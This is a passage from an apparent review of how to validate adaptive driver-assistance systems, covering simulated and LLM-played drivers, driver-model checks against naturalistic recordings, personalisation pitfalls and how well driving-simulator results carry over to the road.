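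GPT's drivers reached the assistant through a different service from the others, so the language model playing the driver wasn't the only difference. But Claude's and Gemini's drivers used the same service, and their results are 50 points apart. More personas would not have solved the problem, because even a thousand played by Claude would only have given a more precise estimate of how Claude plays drivers.

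No real driver took part, so nobody knows which of the three answers is closest to the truth. Zhu and colleagues treat all their findings as hypotheses to test on people. The result about cancelled stops is a better hypothesis than the one about breakfast because it held when the language model changed, although the three models could all be wrong in the same way.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service-style tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The same flaws would make tests of driver assistance too easy where mistakes matter most. If a simulated driver patiently answered a question at a busy roundabout, the test would not reveal that the car should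 not have asked it there.

### Learning from simulated partners

If an assistant also trains on simulated people, it can learn to depend on their peculiarities. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues studied this with *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup together. Software trained with copies of itself did very well with those copies and much worse with people. Software trained with a partner fitted to recordings of human play did better with people than the self-trained software did, but its advantage was smaller than with simulated humans.

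Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, show how the problem arises. Software that practises with itself settles on arbitrary habits, such as always going round the counter to the left, and then relies on its partner to share them. In one simulated kitchen, a cook holding an onion below a pot could step left or use the pot, and separately trained cooks were split between the two. Zhang and colleagues trained new software with a range of such partners in many kitchens. When paired with 73 human players, it scored higher than software trained by five other methods, and the players found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

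Other studies had similar results. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), software that estimated its partner's strategy during play scored higher than two alternatives in a study with 119 people. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing an adaptive assistant, and its result is encouraging. But people remain harder to work with than software. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), scores were generally lower with 40 human players than with artificial partners, partly because the people varied in experience. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), software partners with human-like limits on perception and movement behaved much like real players but varied less. A planned study will check whether rankings obtained with software partners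 hold with people.

In a cooking game, both players want the same thing, and a misunderstanding loses them a bowl of soup. Drivers may not want an assistant's help, so the method would probably work less well for them than these results suggest.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how misleading a simulated person can be. They trained copies of one small writing and chat assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

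| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user fitted to human data |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fitted user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested only with the role-playing user. But when 283 people compared the assistants, they preferred the one trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fitted user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. Using a larger language model for the role-playing user made no significant difference, but using a larger one for the fitted user did help.

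A developer could have seen the problem from the gap between 72.9 and 82.5 before any person took part. Developers should therefore keep some simulated drivers out of training, preferably ones built in a different way, and use them only for tests. Even this check overstated the benefit of training, because the fitted user scored the role-play-trained assistant 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people noticed no improvement.

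Simulated users can do better than this when they resemble particular people. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing, simulated users with profiles of real users' backgrounds and message styles gave ratings that correlated at about 0.7 with human judgements. That correlation is high enough to narrow down a list of designs, but not to choose between two that perform similarly. A similar test of an adaptive driving assistant would need simulated drivers whose reactions to alerts are based on those of real drivers. Recordings of ordinary driving can supply these reactions only if the cars gave alerts.

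### Finding faults and harmful help

A simulated driver can expose a fault by behaving in a way that some real person might, even if most people wouldn't. If an assistant permanently stops alerting after three ignored alerts, one simulated driver who ignores three alerts and then needs a fourth would reveal the problem. Passing a test shows much less, because the result applies only to drivers who resemble the simulated ones.

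Simulation can also eliminate poor designs before anyone recruits volunteers to test them. In *Dreaming to Assist*, one of the rival assistants learned by imitating examples of driving. Simulated drivers made less progress along the track with it than with no help, on both stretches of track and for every driving goal. Sometimes it got stuck between passing on the left and passing on the right and hardly moved. *Dreaming to Assist* also says that helping a driver to go right when they want to go left would probably cause collisions or spins. That mismatch would be worth simulating deliberately.

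The most useful test for an adaptive assistant may be to make its driver model wrong on purpose. The developer varies the simulated driver across the whole plausible range, keeps the assistant's driver model fixed, and looks for the point where the assistance starts to do harm. The 2022 equations can be used for a small version of this test. Suppose an assistant's driver model includes the assumption that alerts work, and the assistant gives one every ten time steps (two seconds). Suppose also that each alert takes up an attentive driver's attention for one time step, an effect that the original model leaves out. The driver then loses a tenth of their attentive time to the alerts.

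| True alert effect (η) | Time distracted, if 80% without alerts | Time distracted, if 20% without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 81% | 27% |

The alerts help the often-distracted driver as long as η is above about 0.02, but they do harm for the attentive driver unless η is above about 0.09. An assistant that alerts everyone equally could therefore help often-distracted drivers slightly while making attentive drivers worse, and its average score might still look good.

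The thresholds depend on how much attention an alert is assumed to take up, so a developer would repeat the calculation with other values and with alerts that lose their effect over time. But the developer can use the result without knowing η exactly. Under these assumptions, a trial with attentive drivers would have to show that the alerts cut distraction by more than about nine percentage points, before counting the attention they take up.

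## How should a driver model be checked against recordings of real drivers?

A developer can compare a driver model with recordings of real people before the model influences any car. The best recordings are naturalistic data, which show people driving on ordinary roads without an experimenter's script. The comparison is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk, but it is easy to do badly, because a model can be close to the recordings on average and still get the few things wrong that an assistant depends on.

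### Manoeuvre first, execution second

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) propose a three-step check in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They wrote it for self-driving cars that predict what the drivers around them will do, but it also suits an assistant's model of its own driver.

1. Choose naturalistic recordings and extract comparable situations, such as every lane change or every left turn across traffic. Software should select them by the type of situation. Selecting by finer details, such as cars that reached a certain speed, removes the variety that the model has to cope with. Siebinga and colleagues prefer recordings from drones or roadside cameras, because people who know about a recording may drive differently.
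2. Check whether the model picks the manoeuvre that the person picked. This is tactical behaviour. Each prediction goes into exactly one category, and the categories include things that the recorded drivers never did, such as crashing.
3. Check how the model carries out the manoeuvre, for example how much room it leaves and when it moves. This is operational behaviour. The right measures depend on the manoeuvre and come from research on human driving. The developer skips predictions that failed the second step, since it hardly matters how smoothly a predicted car brakes if it then leaves the road.

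*Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026), a paper on lorries, also divides its driver model into a tactical and an operational part. It compares the model with data from a driving simulator and from lorries in real traffic.

### A published model on German motorways

Siebinga and colleagues tried their method on a published model that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a driver's trade-offs. The model's reward had four features: keeping to a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding other vehicles. The recordings came from highD, a collection of drone footage of German motorways, and contained 5,581 single lane changes to the left.

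The fitting procedure failed for 2,302 of these lane changes, leaving 3,279 models, each fitted to one lane change. Each model then drove from the same starting position in the same traffic, with the exact future paths of the surrounding vehicles as input.

| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 18.1% |
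| Left the road | 15.0% |

The model chose the right manoeuvre in only 40% of cases, even in the same situation it had learned from. When it did change lanes, it left too small a gap to the vehicle ahead, averaging 0.85 seconds as it crossed the line, compared with 1.05 seconds for people. It was also closing that gap much faster. At the average closing rate, it would have hit the vehicle in about 2 seconds, compared with about 5 for the human drivers.

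The collisions came from the way the model represented danger. It penalised driving inside a fixed-size zone around each vehicle, but people changing lanes in traffic often drove through that zone. The software could fit this behaviour only by giving collisions a low weight, as if the driver barely minded them, so fitting the model to real people made its flaw worse. With that weight, nothing in the model favoured entering the zone in the next lane, so it stayed in its lane and ran into the vehicle ahead.

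A better version of the model might do well. This one planned only a fifth of a second ahead and learned from a single lane change per driver, although Siebinga and colleagues doubt that more data would fix the reward. The test included only drivers who changed lanes, so a model that always changed lanes would have scored 100%. A developer should also include stretches where people could have changed lanes and didn't.

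### Why average position error misleads

Developers often judge a model by how far its predicted positions are from the recorded ones. The usual measure is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance. RMSE does not account for how dangerous an error is. Suppose a driver passes a lorry with 40 centimetres to spare. A prediction that puts the car half a metre too close to the lorry has a small error, but it predicts a collision. A prediction that puts a car ten metres too far along an empty lane has an error 20 times as large, but that error is probably harmless.

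Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, looked for particular human behaviours in the predictions of three learned models. They trained the models on recordings from two American motorways, US 101 and I-80. Each model received three seconds of a car's movement and predicted the next five. The models' position errors at five seconds were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 metres.

All three models reproduced who goes first at a merge almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match. This included the model with the largest position error, which predicted each car without considering the others. Differences in position error therefore did not indicate how well the models reproduced this behaviour.

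The models did worse at courtesy lane changes, where a driver already on the motorway moves over for a car that is joining. On US 101, people moved over significantly more often when the two cars would otherwise have reached the merging point within a second of each other. None of the models reproduced this difference, and the one with the smallest position error predicted very few of these lane changes. However, the human pattern could be due to chance, since it was significant in only one of ten combinations of motorway and time window.

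The models also came within 30 centimetres of another vehicle more often than the real drivers did. The test itself may account for some of this, because the surrounding cars kept to their recorded paths and couldn't make way. Still, a developer would want to know about it, and the position errors didn't reveal it. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that asking how low an average error must be is "fundamentally ill-posed", because no average error would show which behaviours a model has learned.

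### How accurate does the model need to be?

A developer cannot check a driver model against every human behaviour and has to choose which to check. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model needs to be accurate about the behaviours that the success of the interaction is sensitive to. By success they mean safety, performance and human satisfaction.

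Markkula and Dogar imagine a driver surrounded by cars that models control. If everyone is simply following the car ahead, the models may only need to reproduce ordinary speeds, gaps and braking. Once cars merge and change lanes, the simulated drivers also have to pursue consistent goals, signal their intentions and respond to other drivers' signals. Even in simple car-following, if the simulated drivers never brake late or hard, a car designed around them won't be defensive enough. Markkula and Dogar suggest that including these rare extremes may be enough, without modelling in detail where each driver was looking.

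This standard is much stricter for some assistants than others. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017) reran 34 real rear-end crashes from an American naturalistic study, adding either a collision warning or automatic emergency braking. The estimated share of crashes that the warning would have prevented varied greatly with the kind of driver model used, while the estimate for automatic braking varied little. A warning can prevent a crash only if the driver reacts to it, so an assistant that gives alerts needs a good model of how people respond to them.

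The developer also needs recordings of the situations that matter. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested two driver models from UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that take over the driving on motorways. The models represent a "competent and careful" driver against whom an authority can judge the system. Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in, removed the real driver's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 would have ended in a crash.

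One model typically braked half a second later than the real driver had, and it crashed in three fast cut-ins where the real drivers had not. It waited until the other car was 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then added a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds, however quickly the other car was moving across. The second model avoided every crash but typically braked 0.7 seconds before the real driver had, sometimes in response to small movements that a careful driver might ignore. An earlier study had compared both models with everyday motorway driving. Olleja and colleagues argue that such data are not enough, and that developers should also use near-crashes and crashes.

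Siebinga and colleagues accept that an inaccurate model can be good enough if the controller using it still works safely, but they want developers to report the model's errors because somebody may reuse it or extend the controller. Reporting them matters particularly for adaptive assistants, which can gain new functions through software updates. An error in predicted following distance might be harmless while the assistant only warns about distraction, but become dangerous when an update lets it control speed. Markkula and Dogar's standard is the better guide to whether a model is ready for one assistant, but meeting it for that assistant doesn't show that the model is ready for another.

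### Is it really the driver's style?

A model can describe drivers in general very well and still be useless for describing an individual driver. Researchers can't check this with drone footage. The highD cameras each cover about 400 metres of road and follow a vehicle for 14 seconds on average, with no way to find the same driver again. Researchers instead need recordings of repeated trips by people they can identify. Those people will know they are being recorded, so researchers lose the advantage of cameras that drivers don't notice.

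In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) assembled 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people in 115 vehicle models. They found that apparent personal style often comes from the car, the place or the driving conditions. Someone who commutes through a city brakes more than someone who lives beside a motorway, whatever their temperaments. Driving conditions and the vehicle explained 29% to 60% of the variation in simple measures of behaviour.

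To separate these influences, Wang and colleagues tested whether software could detect if two recordings came from the same driver, using only drivers who were not in its training data. They then repeated the test with pairs matched for vehicle model, type of driving, speed and, where relevant, the gap to the vehicle ahead. In the table, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

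| What the software used | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Simple driving statistics | 0.707 | 0.550 |
| Patterns learned from the car's movements | 0.935 | 0.811 |
| Video of the road ahead | 0.937 | 0.675 |

The video seemed as informative as the car's movements until the conditions matched. Much of the video's success probably came from recognising places, since people tend to drive the same routes. The learned movement patterns remained much more informative under matched conditions, so drivers do have something like a personal style.

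Recognising a driver is different from predicting what they will do. When Wang and colleagues gave their software a few minutes of a new driver's earlier driving, its error in predicting the next five seconds fell by only about 0.8%. With this data, the software gave a higher probability to what actually happened for only 55% of new drivers. The patterns that were best for recognising drivers didn't improve the predictions.

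These results don't rule out larger benefits for an assistant with months of data, because half of the drivers contributed less than about 20 minutes of data in moving traffic. But a developer should always compare a personal model with the same model without the personal information. Otherwise, the model may predict well only because most people drive similarly on the same stretch of road.

### Testing on drivers the model has never met

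The standard way to check whether a method will work for a new driver is to train the model on every driver except one, test it on that driver, and repeat this for each driver. Many researchers don't test on any new data. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of one family of models of road users' decisions, found only four publications that predicted observations withheld from fitting and three that used an independent dataset.

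Training data can also include information about the test driver. *Cross-Scenario Controller Parameter Transformation from Real-World Driving Data through Flow Matching* (2026) generates cruise-control settings for drivers who were not in the main model's training data, but one component was trained on all the drivers. The paper acknowledges that this makes its results optimistic. It also reports results for the best-served and worst-served drivers separately, which should be standard practice.

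A more serious leak affects *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a wristband to estimate how aware four men were while supervising a Level 2 car on public highways. Models for individual drivers were right 92.68% of the time, compared with 54% for models trained on several drivers. However, the researchers cut each recording into 30-second windows that started three seconds apart, then split the windows at random between training and testing. Neighbouring windows share 27 of their 30 seconds, so many test windows had a near copy in the training data, which weakens the apparent case for personalisation. Holding out whole trips, preferably from another day, would give a more believable figure.

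Wei, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-DZ*, tested their software on drivers whose data they had left out of training. The software predicts whether a driver approaching a yellow light will stop. For 20 drivers in a simulator, it was right 90.2% of the time on average, but only 77% for one driver and 66% for another. Each of these two drivers made 47 approaches, and if the software's true accuracy for a driver were 90%, it would almost never score 66% by chance. In a smaller test with six people in a real car, the lowest score was 78%, but that driver made only nine approaches, so two wrong predictions produced that score.

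According to Wei and colleagues, the worst-served simulator driver stopped about as often as they kept going, which makes their behaviour hard for any model to predict. An assistant can still handle such a driver sensibly if it acts more cautiously when the model's confidence is low. So developers should also check that this confidence is accurate. About 90% of the predictions the model makes with 90% confidence should be right, and this should also hold for the worst-served drivers.

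Wei and colleagues' test doesn't cover new owners, who have no profile yet. The software had not trained on the left-out driver's approaches, but it still received a profile based on that driver's past behaviour. Developers need a separate test of how the assistant behaves until it has a new owner's profile.

### When a good average hides a badly served group

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 drivers, ten of whom use hand controls instead of pedals. The invented figures below show how often each model correctly predicts whether a driver will stop.

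| Model | 90 drivers with pedals | 10 drivers with hand controls | Average of all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Personalised | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |

The personalised model has the better average, but it raises the error rate for drivers with hand controls from 20% to 40%. Averaging over predictions instead of drivers makes this even harder to see. If each driver with pedals contributes 20 approaches and each driver with hand controls contributes five, the personalised model scores 94%. Real datasets can be at least as uneven. In Wang and colleagues' data, for example, ten drivers account for 39% of the moving time. A developer should therefore score each driver first, then check the average, the lowest scores and the results for each group.

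A random sample may miss a rare group. If 2% of customers use hand controls, a test with 20 randomly chosen drivers has a 67% chance of including none of them. The developer would need 149 drivers for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one person can't represent the group. It makes more sense to recruit such drivers deliberately, along with novices, very old drivers and others whom the training data barely cover. The test should also check whether the assistant detects when a new driver is unlike those in its training data and returns to its standard settings.

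### Does the profile still fit weeks later?

Drivers change, so a profile that fitted in May may be wrong by August. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues recorded each person in a single intensive session, so they couldn't measure such changes. Wang and colleagues used different drives for learning and testing, which is better, but two drives could still be only a day apart.

To test a driver model directly, a developer could build a profile from a driver's first month of recordings, freeze it, and use it to predict the driver's behavior in the second and third months. The developer would then compare its predictions with those from a model of the average driver and from a profile that keeps updating. If the frozen profile becomes no better than the average model after eight weeks, the assistant shouldn't use a profile that old. If the updating profile does no better than the frozen one, there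 is little reason to keep updating it. The comparison has to use similar driving conditions, because snow or a new commute can change a person's driving enough to make it look like someone else's.

### What recordings of unassisted driving leave out

Recordings of unassisted driving cannot show how a person responds to help. Bart and Homer, the simulated drivers from the highway merge, get distracted equally often without alerts. Their willingness to be influenced by alerts, η, has no effect until an alert arrives, so the lapses in a thousand hours of unassisted driving would fit both drivers' values of η equally well.

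Recordings of real drivers can also lack reactions to automated driving. Wang and colleagues removed every stretch in which automation was active, which was sensible for studying personal style but left no such reactions in the data. Many road recordings also don't show whether the driver was paying attention, so *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) combines motorway recordings with simulator data that include distraction.

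The model of how a driver responds to help needs data from trials with the assistant on. Some recordings of assisted driving already exist. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compares a model of drivers' glances with a year of data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, driven with and without lane assistance. But the dataset contains no personal information, so it can't be used to check a model of one driver. If drivers turned the assistance on mainly on easy roads, any difference between their glances with and without it would partly reflect the roads.

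Srivastava and colleagues, in their work on nudging learners towards useful practice, recorded novices driving with and without assistance and built a separate model from each set of recordings. An adaptive assistant needs a similar comparison on ordinary roads. The trial should randomise alerts, as Feng proposes for simulators, so that the developer doesn't also credit them with the times when drivers would have looked up anyway. It should withhold an alert only where doing so is safe.

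Even then, the assistant will learn slowly about any one person. If a driver heeds six out of ten real alerts, the true rate at which they heed such alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. For a long time, the assistant will have to rely mostly on how other drivers responded. Developers should therefore also test its predicted responses on drivers whose data was not used to fit the model.

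Drivers also adjust to the particular assistant they have. In *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), a simulator study of a system that gave driving advice, participants changed their driving to suit it. One described "gaming the system" by expecting a high recommendation and then a low one. A developer who changes when or how the assistant helps therefore needs to run a new trial.

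## What do driving-simulator experiments show, and how far do they carry over to the road?

Real people usually first try an adaptive assistant in a driving simulator, where they sit in a mock-up car and drive on a virtual road. Their reactions are real, so researchers don't have to choose a number for how willing the driver is to heed alerts, as the programmers of Bart and Homer did. But people may drive differently in a simulator because a crash can't hurt them.

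### A cruise control that learns from overrides

Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work for Porsche, tested the speed-control function that learns from overrides. The production version uses a map to plan a speed for the road ahead. It keeps to the legal limit, slows down in time for lower limits, speeds up only after passing a higher one, and adjusts its speed to the curvature of bends. Drivers can override it with the pedals or change the set speed, but it doesn't store these corrections, so they have to repeat them on the next trip.

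The adaptive version revises its plan after each drive. The group had found in earlier recordings from real roads that drivers consistently override at particular places, such as a few bends on their commute, but not at all similar places. The software therefore changes the planned speed only around those places. It processes each pedal override in three steps.

1. It stretches the override backwards along the road, because drivers react only after the car has started doing something they dislike. A point at distance d moves to d − 0.5 × (e − d), where e is the distance at which the override ended. The start can move back by at most three seconds of travel, and by less near tight bends.
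2. It adjusts the speeds in the stretched section so that they join up with the speed just before it.
3. It averages the result with the planned speed, because people tend to overcorrect, and then smooths it.

If the driver presses the accelerator from the 100-metre mark to the 200-metre mark, the stretched section runs from 50 to 200 metres. Ignoring smoothing, if the car planned 70 km/h and the driver drove at 80, the software plans 75 for the next drive. If the driver accelerates to 80 again, it then plans 77.5, so each drive closes half of the remaining gap. The software copies changes to the set speed in full instead of averaging them.

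The 43 participants drove a winding 4.5-kilometre rural road in a simulator with a moving platform. After two practice drives, they did three drives with the ordinary function and three with the adaptive one, which had already learned from their second ordinary drive. On the third drive of each set, the researchers asked them not to override the function, so that they could experience its final speeds.

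| Measure | Ordinary function | Adaptive function |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under pedal override | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time under set-speed override | 39.76% | 12.42% |
| Time under any override | 54.68% | 22.97% |

Of the participants, 34 rated the adaptive function higher, six rated it lower and three gave both the same score. Calculated from the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in satisfaction is about 0.33 to 0.83 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

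The researchers' method of counting overrides exaggerates the fall in override time. With the ordinary function, a changed set speed counted as an override for as long as it was active. The adaptive function applied earlier changes by itself, and only new ones counted. A driver who wanted an extra 5 km/h on a long straight could therefore go from overriding for most of it to not overriding at all, while being saved only one movement of a lever, which is a real but small convenience. The pedal figures, which fell by 46%, are a better guide to the effort saved.

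Practice may explain some of the improvement too. Everyone tried the ordinary function first and had driven the same road five times before reaching the adaptive one. They also knew that the functions adjusted to their preferences in some way. Schwager and colleagues could not reverse the order, because the adaptive function needed overrides to learn from. But a control group could have driven with the ordinary function in both halves, and any gain in that group would have shown the effect of practice.

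The researchers recruited participants internally, from various departments, and accepted only regular users of driver assistance. That saved time on training but left out people who are new to such systems or avoid them. The whole session lasted an hour, so the trial can't show whether drivers would eventually stop overriding the system or whether they would still like the learned speeds after a few months.

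### Slips of the foot and unexplained speeds

The software treated every override as deliberate. Some were accidental, and the drivers affected found it difficult and irritating to make the car unlearn them. Under the averaging rule, one slip takes several trips to undo. If an accidental press takes the car from 70 to 90 km/h, the next plan is 80. If the driver then holds the car to 70 on each trip, the plan falls to 75 and then to 72.5. Schwager and colleagues suggest learning only from overrides that the driver repeats at the same place, after software has filtered out the irrelevant ones.

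Participants most often complained that the car gave no explanation for its speed. The display could show a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier override. Although 40 of the 43 participants preferred the adaptive function's speeds, only 34 gave it the higher overall rating. Several of those who liked its speeds but preferred the ordinary function overall gave the lack of explanation as their main reason. They would have liked an icon or a short message.

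A simulated driver could have tested for both problems only if its programmer had thought of them. If it had been programmed to rate the car by its speeds, it would have rated the adaptive version higher without taking the display into account.

### Takeover requests and a voice assistant

Other simulator studies have tested only parts of an adaptive assistant. *Your Interface, Your Control* describes two experiments on takeover requests, which tell the driver of a Level 3 car to start driving again. In the first, 29 people typed city names or searched for shapes on a tablet while the car drove itself. Seven seconds before a collision, a warning appeared either in their line of sight on the virtual windscreen or on a screen beside the steering wheel. They missed 3 of 116 warnings on the windscreen and 15 of 116 on the screen beside the wheel.

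The researchers then grouped the participants by their eye movements. One group reacted about equally fast to both displays. The other missed 14 of the 18 warnings, 12 of them on the lower screen, and reacted about a second faster to the windscreen if a miss counts as seven seconds. The groups overlapped considerably, but even a clean division would not have justified adapting the display to the driver, because the windscreen was at least as good as the lower screen for both groups. The paper nevertheless recommends the lower screen for hazards in simple surroundings, where reactions were about three-quarters of a second faster with the windscreen.

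The second experiment gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. On average, they took over with 1.3, 4.6 and 8.3 seconds left, so they used about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. With 12 seconds, people took only about one second longer than with 4, although they felt less rushed. There was no significant evidence that extra time helped more in busy traffic than on a quiet road, which would have been a reason to adapt the time to the surroundings. Both experiments compared fixed settings, and neither tested an adaptive version.

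Susak and colleagues let their voice assistant change between drives. Each participant completed 28 drives in two blocks. In one block, the software learned how much the assistant should do without being asked. In the other, the researchers set this from a personality questionnaire, and the software adjusted only the alert volume and visual cues. Participants' ratings of usefulness and predictability were high throughout with the questionnaire, but took several drives to improve with the learned version. A short questionnaire could therefore help new owners, whose assistants have no data to learn from yet.

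The trial had no comparison drives with random settings, so the ratings may have risen partly because participants expected the assistant to improve. Four of the 19 participants said they focused so much on the sounds that they missed changes in the visual cues, so the software was partly adjusting things they hadn't noticed. The software also aimed only to improve participants' ratings, and a driver can be pleased with an assistant that takes their eyes off the road. One participant thought that having to answer its questions could be dangerous. Susak and colleagues recommend including drives with random settings in future work and call for tests in real vehicles.

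### Absolute and relative validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same numerical values as the road, and relative validity if the effects have the same direction and order but the values differ. Researchers usually trace the distinction to G. J. Blaauw, who compared driving in a simulator and in an instrumented car in 1982. *Beyond Basics*, a paper on how well simulators reproduce vehicle dynamics, uses alcohol as an example of relative validity. People might drive at different speeds in the simulator and on the road, but the simulator has relative validity if drinking changes their driving in a similar way in both.

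Relative validity is enough for choosing between two designs. If drivers notice windscreen warnings more often than warnings on a lower screen, both in the simulator and on the road, a designer can choose the windscreen from simulator results even if people miss more warnings on the road. Setting a value in the car, such as how many seconds before a hazard an alert must come, requires absolute validity. A designer can't get that value from a simulator in which people react faster than they do in traffic.

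Absolute validity matters more for adaptive assistants because they continually convert a driver's behaviour into numbers. Porsche's comparison of its two functions requires only relative validity. But if a customer trained a function in a simulator and then loaded the learned speeds into a car, those speeds would have to match the ones the customer would choose on the road.

### How often do simulators match the road?

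*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) examined 44 studies that compared simulated driving with driving on a road. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and neither in a third. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid, so the moving platform in Porsche's study does not guarantee that the study's results will carry over to the road.

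In *Driving simulator for road safety design*, Meocci, Terrosi and colleagues (2024) compared virtual tests of road-safety measures with field tests. They found relative validity overall and absolute validity on some stretches of road. They recommend the simulator for preliminary assessments of a design's effectiveness.

In *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler tested something closer to an adaptive assistant, a smartphone app that helped drivers with traffic lights. Drivers used it both in a simulator and in real traffic. The app reduced speeding and fuel use in both, but less on the road. No measure had absolute validity. A developer with only the simulator results would have correctly expected a benefit but overestimated its size.

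There is less evidence about takeovers. Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Research Into Human Factors Issues*, asked 20 people to rate how willing they were to resume control of an automated car, and how safe they felt, in various situations on the road and in a simulator. Even if the ratings matched perfectly, that would not show that people take over as quickly or as well on the road as in a simulator.

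A simulator can also be valid for one measure but not another. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, participants did the same driving tasks in a simulator and on the road after taking a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a form of the active ingredient in cannabis. The simulator reproduced their weaving quite closely, but they reacted to speed changes by the car in front significantly sooner in the simulator than on the road. On the placebo, they took an average of 2.29 seconds to react in the simulator and 2.75 seconds on the road. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly 13 metres in the extra time. An assistant that timed its alerts using the simulator results would give drivers on the road too little time to react.

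On other measures, drivers can perform worse in a simulator than on the road. *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle* reported 0.48 lane departures per minute in a simulator and 0.19 on the road. At those rates, a lane-keeping assistant would have about two and a half times as many departures to correct in the simulator, so it might seem more useful there than it would be to a customer.

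### Do drivers differ in the same way on the road?

For adaptive assistance, the differences between drivers must also carry over from the simulator to the road. A simulator experiment could correctly estimate the average benefit of an alert but misidentify which drivers benefit. In *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions*, Costello, Barco and colleagues tested 61 people aged 66 to 92 in a simulator and on the road, using the same system to score errors in both. They found only modest evidence that the results corresponded. A driver profile that is accurate in a simulator may therefore be inaccurate when that person drives their own car.

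*Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles*, the 2026 paper on lorries, shows more clearly what can go wrong. Eight professional drivers drove a simulated 40-tonne lorry along a country road for about ten minutes. The researchers also analysed logs of real lorries going round about 49,000 bends. Because people judge speed poorly in simulators, the researchers ignored the speeds at which drivers entered the simulated bends and used only the middle of each bend, where the platform's sideways movement gave drivers a better sense of their speed.

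They described speed in a bend as

v = v₀ × (R / 250)^δ,

where R is the bend's radius in metres, v₀ is the speed in a bend with a radius of 250 metres, and δ is how strongly drivers slow down for tighter bends. If drivers always kept to the same comfortable sideways acceleration, δ would be 0.5.

| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in a 250-metre bend (v₀) | 60 km/h | 54.5 km/h |
| Slowing for tighter bends (δ) | 0.23 | 0.46 |
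| Speed this implies in a 125-metre bend | 51 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Variation between drivers or lorries | 16% | 5.6% |
| Remaining variation | 4.8% | 17.7% |

People slowed down for tighter bends both in the simulator and on the road. But an assistant using the simulator's numbers would take a 125-metre bend at 51 km/h instead of 40, with about two-thirds more sideways acceleration. This gap remained even after the researchers had discarded the data they trusted least. The comparison is loose, since the drivers and roads were different and the simulated road had no other traffic, but a developer should still not use a δ of 0.23 in a real lorry.

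The last two rows suggest that drivers are harder to tell apart on the road than in the simulator. Once the model has accounted for the radius, differences between drivers make up about 92% of the remaining variance in the simulator, while differences between lorries make up about 9% on the road. The 9% could be too low, because the logs identify lorries and several people may have driven the same one. Still, traffic, visibility and road surface all affect a driver's speed on real roads, and this simulator kept them constant. The eight drivers therefore seemed more distinct and more consistent than they probably would in daily work. An assistant that learned to tell them apart in ten minutes of simulated driving might need far longer on the road, and personalisation might improve it less.

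### Testing whether two results are close enough

Researchers often claim absolute validity because a test found no significant difference between the simulator and the road. *Beyond Basics* even defines absolute validity that way. By this standard, small studies validate a simulator most easily, because with few drivers even a large difference may not be significant.

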